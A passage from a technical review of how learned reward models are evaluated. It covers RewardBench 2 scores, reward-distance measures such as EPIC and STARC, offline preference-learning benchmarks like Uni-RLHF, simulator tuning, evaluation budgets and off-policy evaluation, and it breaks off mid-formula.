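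A reward model that prefers the correct answer to each of three wrong ones 90% of the time will score it above all three on between 70% and 90% of items. The rate is 70% if no two losses fall on the same item and 90% if the losses always occur together. If each answer's score is normally distributed with the same spread, the rate is about 78%. Differences in difficulty between prompts would raise it, because they concentrate the losses on the hard prompts.

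Ties is scored differently because its questions have several correct answers, such as the seven for "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one with whether the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest incorrect one exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a model scores red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.4 and brown 1.0. The gap is 1.4 and the spread is 0.6, so it meets both conditions. A model that scores them 5.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 ranks brown last but fails the second condition, because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 3.0. Training on these scores would teach a policy to answer "red" every time much more strongly than to avoid "brown".

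With three correct and three incorrect answers, random scores would rank all the correct ones above the incorrect ones 5% of the time, so the 25% baseline does not apply here.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt.

### Scores by domain

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading systems, some of them conventional reward models and others general language models acting as judges. These rows show the range (in per cent):

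| System | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
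| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |

The top system has only 8 billion parameters, so size was not decisive. The systems also differ by domain in ways their averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest maths score by a wide margin but the lowest safety and focus scores of all 21 systems. Safety scores range from 88.1 to 96.9, and scores for precise instruction following range from 35.0 to 66.3. QRM-Gemma scores 37.2 on precise instruction following, only 12 points better than guessing.

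Some of these scores are imprecise because the domains are small. Skywork's 66.3 is based on 160 prompts, so its standard error is nearly four points. Skywork's average has a standard error of about one point, so its two-point lead over LMUnit is weak evidence at best of a real difference.

The judges' scores also depend on how the researchers put the question. Malik and colleagues asked each judge to pick the best of the four answers and, separately, to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method gave the better result. Ratings often tied, and the judge then got partial credit. The factuality domain contains only items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earlier agreed with the label when asked which answer was most accurate. It still scored only 73.3% there, so changing the question seems to have altered about a quarter of its verdicts.

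Scores have since risen. The aggregator Wizwand's *reward modeling* page lists a variant of the Skywork model at 86.5 and another entry at 92.1, though the higher score is hard to check because the entry has no model name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 evaluated systems and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

### Signs of fitting to the first benchmark

Once a leaderboard becomes the usual way to judge reward models, developers have reason to choose training data and settings that raise their scores on it, whether or not the models improve elsewhere. Malik and colleagues looked for this by comparing outside models with models they had trained themselves and had not tuned to either version of RewardBench. Among their own models, scores on the first version correlated closely with scores on the second. The correlation was weaker among the outside models, which they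 read as a possible sign that developers had fitted models to the first version.

The inference is reasonable but not secure. The researchers trained their models with one program, a few base models and two data collections, so those models are likely to behave alike. The outside models differ in many more ways. The researchers also made some models deliberately bad by training them on flipped labels, and such extreme cases strengthen a correlation.

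The drop of about 20 points from the first benchmark to the second is weaker evidence that models were tuned to the first. One of the researchers' own models fell from 89.3 to 69.5 without such tuning. Under the bell-curve assumption above, moving from pairs to sets of four would by itself take a model from 90% to 78%, and harder questions can account for the rest.

### Correctness and human preference

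In RewardBench 2, the right answer is one that is accurate, follows an instruction or stays on topic, while other tests use whichever answer people preferred. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark, uses both methods. Its preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Its correctness part uses questions with known answers from five existing tests.

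Correctness labels have a higher ceiling than preference votes, because two careful people who check a sum will agree. They are also less prone to favour polished errors, which many voters would miss. However, they do not cover qualities that nobody can verify, such as whether a condolence letter has the right tone or which of two accurate explanations is clearer. A reward model for a chat assistant has to judge these qualities, and even a perfect score on a correctness benchmark would not show that it can.

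Malik and colleagues compared the benchmarks on 17 of their own reward models. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.95 with PPE's correctness part and 0.89 with its human preference part. Both correlations are raised by three models trained on flipped labels, which had RewardBench 2 scores as low as 6.1. Without those three, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 with correctness and 0.46 with preference. Both kinds of benchmark easily identify a broken reward model, but the choice between correctness and preference labels matters when ranking competent ones, because the benchmarks agree much less about which is best.

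Malik and colleagues used best-of-N sampling and PPO to test whether either kind of score predicts the quality of a language model trained with the reward.

### Comparing a learned reward with the true one

In a simulated control task, the designer has the true reward in code and can compare the learned reward with it directly, without labelled pairs. Subtracting one from the other does not show whether they favour the same policies. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

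Another harmless change, called potential shaping, is harder to recognise. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Each step adds the new state's potential and subtracts the old one's. Over a long run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

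When shaping terms are summed over a short segment, the potentials of the first and last states do not cancel. A shaped reward can therefore rank labelled segments wrongly, which would lower its pairwise accuracy, and still lead to the same best policy.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both scaling and shaping. First comes canonicalisation, which converts every reward that differs only by shaping to a single standard form:

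$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and A is a random action. The terms in the bracket are the average rewards for leaving the new state, for leaving the old state, and for a random move. Raising a state's potential changes the direct reward and these averages by amounts that cancel.

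The next step takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves and turns it into the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation ignores scale.

### An example with three states

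Take three states, A, B and C, and suppose that a policy can move from any state to any other or stay where it is. The true reward is 2 for moving to A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and γ is 0.5. Now add shaping with potentials of −6, 0 and 6. The shaped rewards are:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −7 | −5 | −3 |

This reward gives its largest value in every row to going to C, but it heavily penalises any move out of C. Staying at A for ever earns 10 in total, while visiting C and then returning to A earns 8. Under the true reward the same two plans earn 4 and 2, so the order and the gap are unchanged.

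The plain correlation between the two rewards over the nine moves is −0.32, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.81, as if the rewards tended to disagree. Canonicalisation corrects this. For staying at A, the shaped reward is 5. The average over moves that start at A is 7, and the average over all moves is 1, so the canonical reward for staying at A is 5 + 0.5 × 7 − 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The same calculation gives 0 for every move to B and −1 for every move to C. The true reward gives the same values, so the EPIC distance is 0.

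A learned reward might instead give 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Its standard form is 1, −1 and 0, and its correlation with the true reward and EPIC distance from it are both 0.5. A policy trained on this reward would still go to A and get a perfect score. If something later blocked the way to A, the policy would go to C, the worst state. Gleave and colleagues use this ranking error to argue that a good policy in one environment is poor evidence of a good reward.

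They also prove that a small distance limits the damage. The loss from following the best policy for the learned reward, measured by the true reward R, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}.$$

K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the set used for the comparison, and ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the reward. For the learned reward above, with all nine moves weighted equally, the bound is about 186. No policy can lose more than 4 in this task, and the learned reward's best policy loses nothing. The bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01, but it does imply that the loss goes to zero as D does, including in environments where nobody has trained a policy.

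### Which states count

The distance depends on which moves enter the correlation and which states enter the averages. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze, where a point must go round a wall to reach a goal. They chose the moves from a random policy, from an expert or from a mixture of the two. To check the distances they also trained policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. (AIRL is a method that learns a reward from demonstrations, and returns closer to zero are better.)

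| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The choice of moves made little difference for the learned rewards. The distance correctly separated the good reward from the bad one in every column, and smaller distances corresponded to better policies even after the wall moved.

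The researchers designed the mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert moves rarely come near that spot, so the distance was tiny, yet a policy trained on this reward performed terribly. Only the mixture went past the wall and then strayed far enough to expose the error. If a stored dataset has no behaviour recorded near such a spot, computing EPIC on the dataset's own moves will also miss the error, as will testing on held-out preference pairs from the same recordings.

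Canonicalisation draws states independently, so it requires rewards for moves that the simulator could never produce, such as a jump across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is unreliable on moves so unlike its training data. The paper proposes a distance called DARD that uses the environment's own transitions when averaging. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case where a sample contains only a few of the possible moves.

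### What STARC repairs

Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC on two grounds. The first applies when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to A or C with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 for landing in A and 0 for C, while another gives 1 for either. Every policy has the same expected reward under both functions, so they rank policies identically. EPIC nevertheless assigns them a positive distance because it compares the reward for each outcome separately.

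The other objection is to EPIC's bound on the loss. In the three-state example, shaping makes the typical size of the reward about four times larger, and the bound grows with it, even though the policies and possible losses stay the same. Skalse and colleagues instead measure the loss relative to the difference between the best and worst available returns, which shaping does not change. They prove that EPIC gives no general bound on this relative loss.

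Their replacement is a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). One version standardises a reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where S′ now follows the environment's real transition probabilities, and V(s) is the total reward that a fixed policy, such as a random one, would expect from state s. Averaging over outcomes removes the differences due to chance, and the V terms remove shaping. The program then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

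A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, up to constant factors, so that loss is small exactly when the distance is small. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance could give a lower bound for every environment. If actions have no effect on what happens next, for instance, even opposite rewards cause no loss. STARC can give a lower bound because each distance applies to only one environment. In the three-state example, blocking the way to A would require recomputing the distance.

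To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same measure of size. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance cut its correlation to 0.052 in one case.

Continuous control tasks are harder because the program has to estimate everything from samples. In Reacher, where a simulated arm moves towards a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 2 (opposite). A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with an added lesser target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the true reward's negative 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so they can rank candidates, but their absolute values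 are a poor guide to how good any candidate is.

With language models, there is no true reward to compare against. For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest substituting a proxy reward trained on a large set of human labels, then measuring how far rewards learned from smaller sets are from the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward, a reward at distance 0.2 from the proxy can be at most 0.3 from the true reward. When the labels come from people, nobody knows how far the proxy is from the true reward, so the comparison measures only agreement with a reward model trained on more data.

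## Training and scoring policies in simulated control tasks

Researchers in simulated control usually judge a learned reward by relabelling the recordings with it and training a policy on them offline. They then run the policy in the simulator, add up the true reward in each episode, average over the episodes and convert the result to a normalised score.

Because the reward model is complete before policy training starts, a researcher can combine any reward model with any offline algorithm. Three algorithms are especially common. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values only for recorded actions, then imitates those actions, giving most weight to those that turned out better than expected. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings. TD3BC modifies TD3, an online algorithm, by adding a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

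The preference labels don't determine the overall level of the relabelled rewards, which depends on details of the reward network and its training. Adding 1 to the reward at every step leaves the predicted preference between two equally long segments unchanged, but it may change the policy. For example, a hopper's episode ends when it falls, so adding 1 per step makes it more worthwhile to stay upright, however slowly the robot moves.

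### Normalised scores

If J is the average true reward that a policy collects per episode, its normalised score on *D4RL* is

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. A policy that averages 5,000 per episode scores

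$$100\times\frac{5000 + 280.18}{12135.0 + 280.18} = 42.5.$$

Every half-cheetah dataset has the same two reference returns, regardless of the quality of its recordings. A score of 42.5 would be poor on recordings that include expert runs, but about what plain imitation achieves on the "medium" recordings, which come from a half-trained policy. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), a library of offline algorithms with published benchmark results, reports 42.4 for imitation on that dataset and 48.3 for IQL with the true reward. A new method that scores 43 there has therefore learned almost nothing from its reward.

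A policy's normalised score can exceed the expert's 100. One algorithm in Tarasov and colleagues' results scores 215.5 on a maze task, and a few scores that high can dominate an average. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, the normalised score is the percentage of successful runs.

### How Uni-RLHF collected its labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, applied this procedure to human labels on an unusually large scale. They paid about 100 crowdworkers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics to label 30 datasets. The labelled clips contain more than 15 million recorded steps. Most tasks have 2,000 pairs, compared with 100 or 500 in the datasets Kim and colleagues labelled. A clip of a walking or running robot has 200 steps and lasts four seconds.

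The workers followed written rules. For the hopper, they were to prefer the robot that jumped steadily, or the one that travelled farther if both did. They could also call a tie. Before starting, they saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained.

Yuan and colleagues filtered the labels by mixing in pairs that experts had already labelled and discarding labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked labels as they arrived and rewrote task descriptions that caused mistakes.

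In a test of these measures on one driving task, a left turn at a junction, five crowdworkers labelled clips first with only the task description, then with the worked examples as well, and finally with the filter added. Accuracy rose each time, and agreement with the experts reached 98%.

That result probably doesn't hold for all 30 tasks. The rules for the left turn begin with whether a car finished or crashed and then compare average speeds, so most pairs have an answer that anyone can check. Whether a hopper's jump looks steady is more a matter of opinion. The filter also raises agreement by design, because it removes the labels of people who disagree with the experts.

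### Scores with true, scripted and crowdsourced rewards

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the true reward, on rewards learned from scripted labels and on rewards learned from the crowd's labels. They used two kinds of reward model. A simple network scores each step separately, while a transformer like Kim and colleagues' also uses earlier steps. The table gives average normalised scores for nine datasets of walking, hopping and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, six AntMaze datasets, and nine from Adroit, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

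| Tasks and algorithm | True reward | Scripted, simple network | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, simple network | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| MuJoCo, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| MuJoCo, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| AntMaze, CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
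| AntMaze, TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Adroit, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Adroit, CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Adroit, TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

With IQL and the simple network, learning the reward from either scripted or crowdsourced labels lowers the MuJoCo score by about eight points. The 0.4-point gap between the two label types could easily be chance, since its standard error, estimated from the spread between runs, is about 1.5 points.

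The results in the table look less impressive next to plain imitation, which uses no reward. In Tarasov and colleagues' results, imitation averages 50.4 on the same MuJoCo datasets, 17.2 on AntMaze and 52.3 on the same nine Adroit datasets. CQL with the crowd's labels and the simple network therefore did no better than imitation on MuJoCo, and none of the learned rewards beat imitation by more than about three points on Adroit. IQL's results on MuJoCo and AntMaze are much stronger evidence that the labels were useful.

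The true-reward scores for IQL and CQL match Tarasov and colleagues' figures to the last digit, so Yuan and colleagues apparently reused them. This is reasonable, because they also used the CORL code and settings. However, the three true-reward scores for the walker in the TD3BC column are CORL's scores for IQL, copied by mistake. The average of 76.5 is correct for TD3BC.

### Is the transformer better?

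Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable than the simple network and better on average, especially where rewards are sparse. With the crowd's labels, the transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine rows.

The exception, IQL on MuJoCo, is due to one dataset, hopper replay, on which the transformer scored 22.7 and the simple network 87.1. Without it, the transformer averages 74.9 and the simple network 71.6. Kim and colleagues, using their own labels for the same recordings, had found the transformer far ahead. Because the result on this dataset can reverse, the dataset is a poor basis for choosing between the two.

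The claim about sparse rewards has little support. The transformer's advantage, averaged over the three algorithms, is 7.1 points on MuJoCo, where the robots earn reward at every step, compared with 5.0 on AntMaze and 3.5 on Adroit.

With scripted labels, the transformer leads in only four of the nine rows. This fits the idea that scripted labels favour networks that score each step separately, but the evidence is weak because the rows share recordings and labels and are therefore far from independent.

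Each learned-reward score is also an average of only three runs. On the expert hammering data, IQL with the simple network and the crowd's labels scored 91.2, with a standard deviation of 62.3. Two successful runs and one failure would produce numbers like these. The other IQL scores on this dataset are all about 127. If this score had also been about 127, the transformer's lead on Adroit would have been 0.8 points instead of 4.8.

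More runs wouldn't remove every source of chance, since all of them use the same labelled pairs. In a smaller test on the hopper replay data with 100 labels, the score was 42.8 with randomly chosen pairs and 63.3 with pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.

### When a learned reward beats the true one

CQL nearly failed on Adroit when trained with the true reward, averaging 2.1, so its roughly 40-point gain with learned rewards is weak evidence that they are better. Tarasov and colleagues describe CQL as extremely sensitive to its settings and found that settings from another software framework sometimes worked badly in theirs, including on Adroit.

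The scale of the rewards is a likely cause of the improvement. The simple network limits its output to between −1 and 1, and CQL has to balance the reward against its penalty for unfamiliar actions, so a penalty that is too weak for the true reward may be strong enough for a smaller one. Human insight can't explain the improvement, because scripted labels raise the score just as much and contain no information beyond the true reward.

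Nearly all the improvement comes from the three datasets of expert behaviour. With the crowd's labels and the transformer, CQL scored 122.4 on the pen, 103.2 on the door and 117.6 on the hammer. With the true reward, it scored within two points of zero on all three. Imitation does about as well as the learned rewards, with 109.7, 105.4 and 126.8. Experiments with zero or deliberately wrong rewards test more directly how much such scores depend on the reward. Yuan and colleagues' list of labelled datasets doesn't include these three, so the "crowdsourced" reward presumably came from labels for other recordings of the same tasks.

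### Atari games and driving

Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs for each of five Atari games and trained policies with a version of CQL for games. They also tested IQL in three driving scenarios. They report the usual game points for Atari, with standard deviations over three runs, and success rates for driving.

| Task | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
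| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cut-in by another car | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The crowd's labels led to a higher average score than scripted labels in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The gap is clearest in Breakout. Many of its two-second clips may contain few or no points for a script to count, whereas a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball. Even so, the crowd's labels led to less than half the score that the true reward did, so the researchers' description of the results as comparable doesn't fit this game.

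In the driving tasks, the "true" reward is a human guess at good driving. The researchers tried several versions before settling on 20 points for reaching the goal, a 40-point penalty for a collision, and smaller terms for lane changes, lost time and other details. The benchmark measures success instead of this reward, so a policy trained on a learned reward can outperform one trained on the hand-written reward. The policy trained on the crowd's labels succeeded in 70% of left turns, compared with 53% for the policy trained on the hand-written reward. It did worse in the other two scenarios, and the averages over all three were almost the same, at 71% and 70%.

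Yuan and colleagues say that human feedback made the driving more conservative. Average speeds only partly support this, because the car was slower when cruising but slightly faster in the other two scenarios.

### Tasks and label budgets in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely mainly on D4RL and Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. The number and origin of labelled pairs vary widely.

Rajaram and colleagues used human labels throughout and added the Adroit pen and a simulated kitchen to the usual walking robots. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its D4RL pairs from Kim and colleagues' collection but replaces the human labels with scripted ones for all but the hopper replay data. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced labels for six datasets of walking and running robots and two AntMaze datasets, and existing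 labels for five Meta-World tasks.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 2,000 preference pairs for each of three Meta-World training tasks and trains the policy on separate recordings that the reward model has relabelled. *PAWS* (2026) reports results for ten Meta-World tasks under the headings 50 and 500, apparently the number of pairs. Label budgets can therefore differ by a factor of about 40, and a higher score in one paper than in another may only reflect more labels.

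Extra labels don't help every method much. DPPO, a 2023 baseline in *PAWS*, learns a policy from preferences without a reward model. Its average success rate over the ten tasks was 12.7% with 50 labels and 13.7% with 500. These rates aren't comparable with results on the original Meta-World, because the *PAWS* experiments randomise the goals and the robot's starting position.

The choice of tasks can also change which method looks best. *OPRIDE* (2026) compares five methods, including its own. Scores for pushing a coffee cup range from 1.3 to 59.4, and the paper's own method scores highest. Scores for closing a box all lie between 15.0 and 17.7. On the basketball task, the paper's method scores 61.4, while the best of the other four scores 82.7.

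### Tuning on the simulator

Researchers are supposed to use the simulator only to score an offline method's final policy. In practice, many train policies with different settings, run them all in the simulator and report the best. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say that such tuning is often extensive and undocumented. Some researchers also use different settings for each task, so in effect they test a different method on each.

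The practice persists partly because it has no easy substitute. Researchers can tune a supervised model on held-out examples. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent, since held-out recordings don't show the consequences of a new policy's actions.

The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, is a simpler form of the same problem. Tarasov and colleagues report both the last checkpoint and the best one, as measured by runs in the simulator. On MuJoCo with the true reward, the averages are:

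| Algorithm | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50.4 | 70.2 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 84.8 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 86.3 |

IQL is ahead of TD3BC in both columns. But if one paper reported TD3BC's best checkpoint and another reported IQL's last, TD3BC would seem three points better. Some of the gain from picking the best checkpoint is also luck, because each MuJoCo evaluation uses only ten episodes and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

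Tuning in the simulator is a bigger problem in preference learning because the simulator score is calculated from the true reward, which the method isn't supposed to know. A researcher who tries 30 settings and keeps the one with the best score has used that reward to choose the policy. Reusing settings from earlier work doesn't entirely remove the problem. The CORL settings that Yuan and colleagues adopted came from experiments with the true reward, so they may work better with that reward than with a learned one.

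### Evaluation budgets

One remedy is to report how performance depends on the number of policies that a researcher may try in the simulator. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call this number the online evaluation budget, B. They estimate the expected score of the best policy out of B chosen at random. If a search has produced N policies with scores $V_1 \le V_2 \le \dots \le V_N$, and the B policies are all different, this is

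$$\theta_B = \sum_{i=B}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{B-1}}{\binom{N}{B}}\,V_i.$$

The fraction is the chance that policy i is the best of those chosen. Suppose three settings of an algorithm produce scores of 20, 50 and 80. The expected best score is 50 with one try, 70 with two and 80 with three. An algorithm that scores 60 with every setting is therefore better with one try but worse with two or three. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's own formula allows the same policy to be chosen twice, which lowers the figure for two tries to 63. A single search provides the figures for every budget up to N.

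Applying the idea to published results for the hopper gave these expected returns, in the simulator's own units:

| Algorithm | 1 policy | 3 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | 30 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

CQL would look far better if only the best result were reported, but the search tried 30 settings for CQL and three for imitation. Imitation did better with budgets of up to three policies, and its best result still beat CQL's expected return with a budget of four. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found similar reversals in ranking on other robots, and imitation also did well with small budgets in simulated finance and energy management.

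Jackson and colleagues count episodes rather than policies, because counting policies leaves out the effort of measuring each one accurately. For each method, they fix a range of settings in advance, train 20 policies with settings from that range, and record the scores of many episodes per policy. A program then draws eight of the policies and simulates tuning. It picks a policy, reads the score of one recorded episode, and chooses which policy to try next, favouring those that look promising or have seldom been tried. After a given number of episodes, it selects the policy that seems best, and the benchmark records that policy's true average score. Jackson and colleagues repeat this simulation 500 times per method.

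Both procedures assume that a bad trial is wasted but does no other harm. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their measure is of limited use in areas such as driving and healthcare, where a single trial of a bad policy can do serious harm.

### Scoring a policy from recordings alone

Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid live trials altogether by estimating a policy's return from recordings of a different policy. The classic method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to a recorded run if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. Let μ be the policy that made the recordings, π the new policy, and $G_i$ the total reward in run i. With n runs of H steps, the estimate is

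$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i.$$

This is correct on average if μ sometimes takes every action that π might take. But the ratios multiply over the length of a run, so the variance can become enormous. Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while π chooses the first 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by either 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. After 100 steps the average squared weight is about 50, so 1,000 recorded runs are roughly as informative as 20 runs of π itself. After 1,000 steps, the length of a full MuJoCo episode, it is about $10^{17}$, and a few runs determine the whole estimate.

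*D4RL* uses simulators to evaluate policies, arguing that off-policy evaluation is too unreliable. It cites a 2017 advertising competition that used off-policy evaluation with an exceptionally large dataset, where the variance was still so high that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Importance weighting also requires the probabilities with which the behavior policy μ chose its actions. For human demonstrations and hand-written controllers, researchers have to estimate these probabilities, which can add bias.

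Fitted Q evaluation uses the recordings to train a network that predicts the total future reward from taking any given action and then following π, and averages the predictions over starting positions. Its variance is lower because it doesn't multiply ratios, but the predictions can be badly wrong for actions that the recordings don't cover.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared fitted Q evaluation with other ways of choosing which policies to try, including ranking them by how closely they match the recorded actions. No method was consistently best. When only a few policies could be tried, picking them at random was often competitive.

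Importance weighting and fitted Q evaluation both need a reward for the recorded runs. A researcher who has only preference data must use the learned reward, so any error in it that skewed the policy during training would also raise the policy's estimated score.

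## Why uninformative rewards can produce high scores

On many offline datasets, a policy can score well in the simulator after training on a reward with no information about the task, so the score isn't the measure of reward quality it is meant to be. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing every reward in recordings from D4RL with zero or with the dataset's average reward, training policies on the altered data and comparing them with policies trained on the true reward.

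### The degradation percentage

Their main results come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than usual. They measure the loss from an uninformative reward as

$$\text{degradation} = 100\times\frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\,0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}.$$

$J_{\text{true}}$ is the return after training on the true reward. $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of three other figures: the return after training with every reward set to zero, the return after training with every reward set to the average, and a figure labeled "random". The random figure is the same for every dataset of a given robot, so it is evidently the return of a policy that acts at random.

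In maze2d-medium, a ball has to reach a fixed goal in a maze. The true reward led to a return of 134.6, the best alternative to 44.8 and the worst to 30.5, so the degradation is

$$100\times\frac{134.6-44.8}{134.6-30.5} = 86\%.$$

For hopper-medium, the average reward led to a higher return than the true one, so the degradation is 0%. These are some of the results, each averaged over three runs:

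| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Zero reward | Average reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| flow-merge-random | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
| kitchen-complete | 25.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 2.5% | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 |
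| halfcheetah-expert | 0.0% | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 |
| hopper-medium | 0.0% | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 |

With zero rewards, AWR is plain imitation. It multiplies the log-probability of each recorded action by a weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{G - V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

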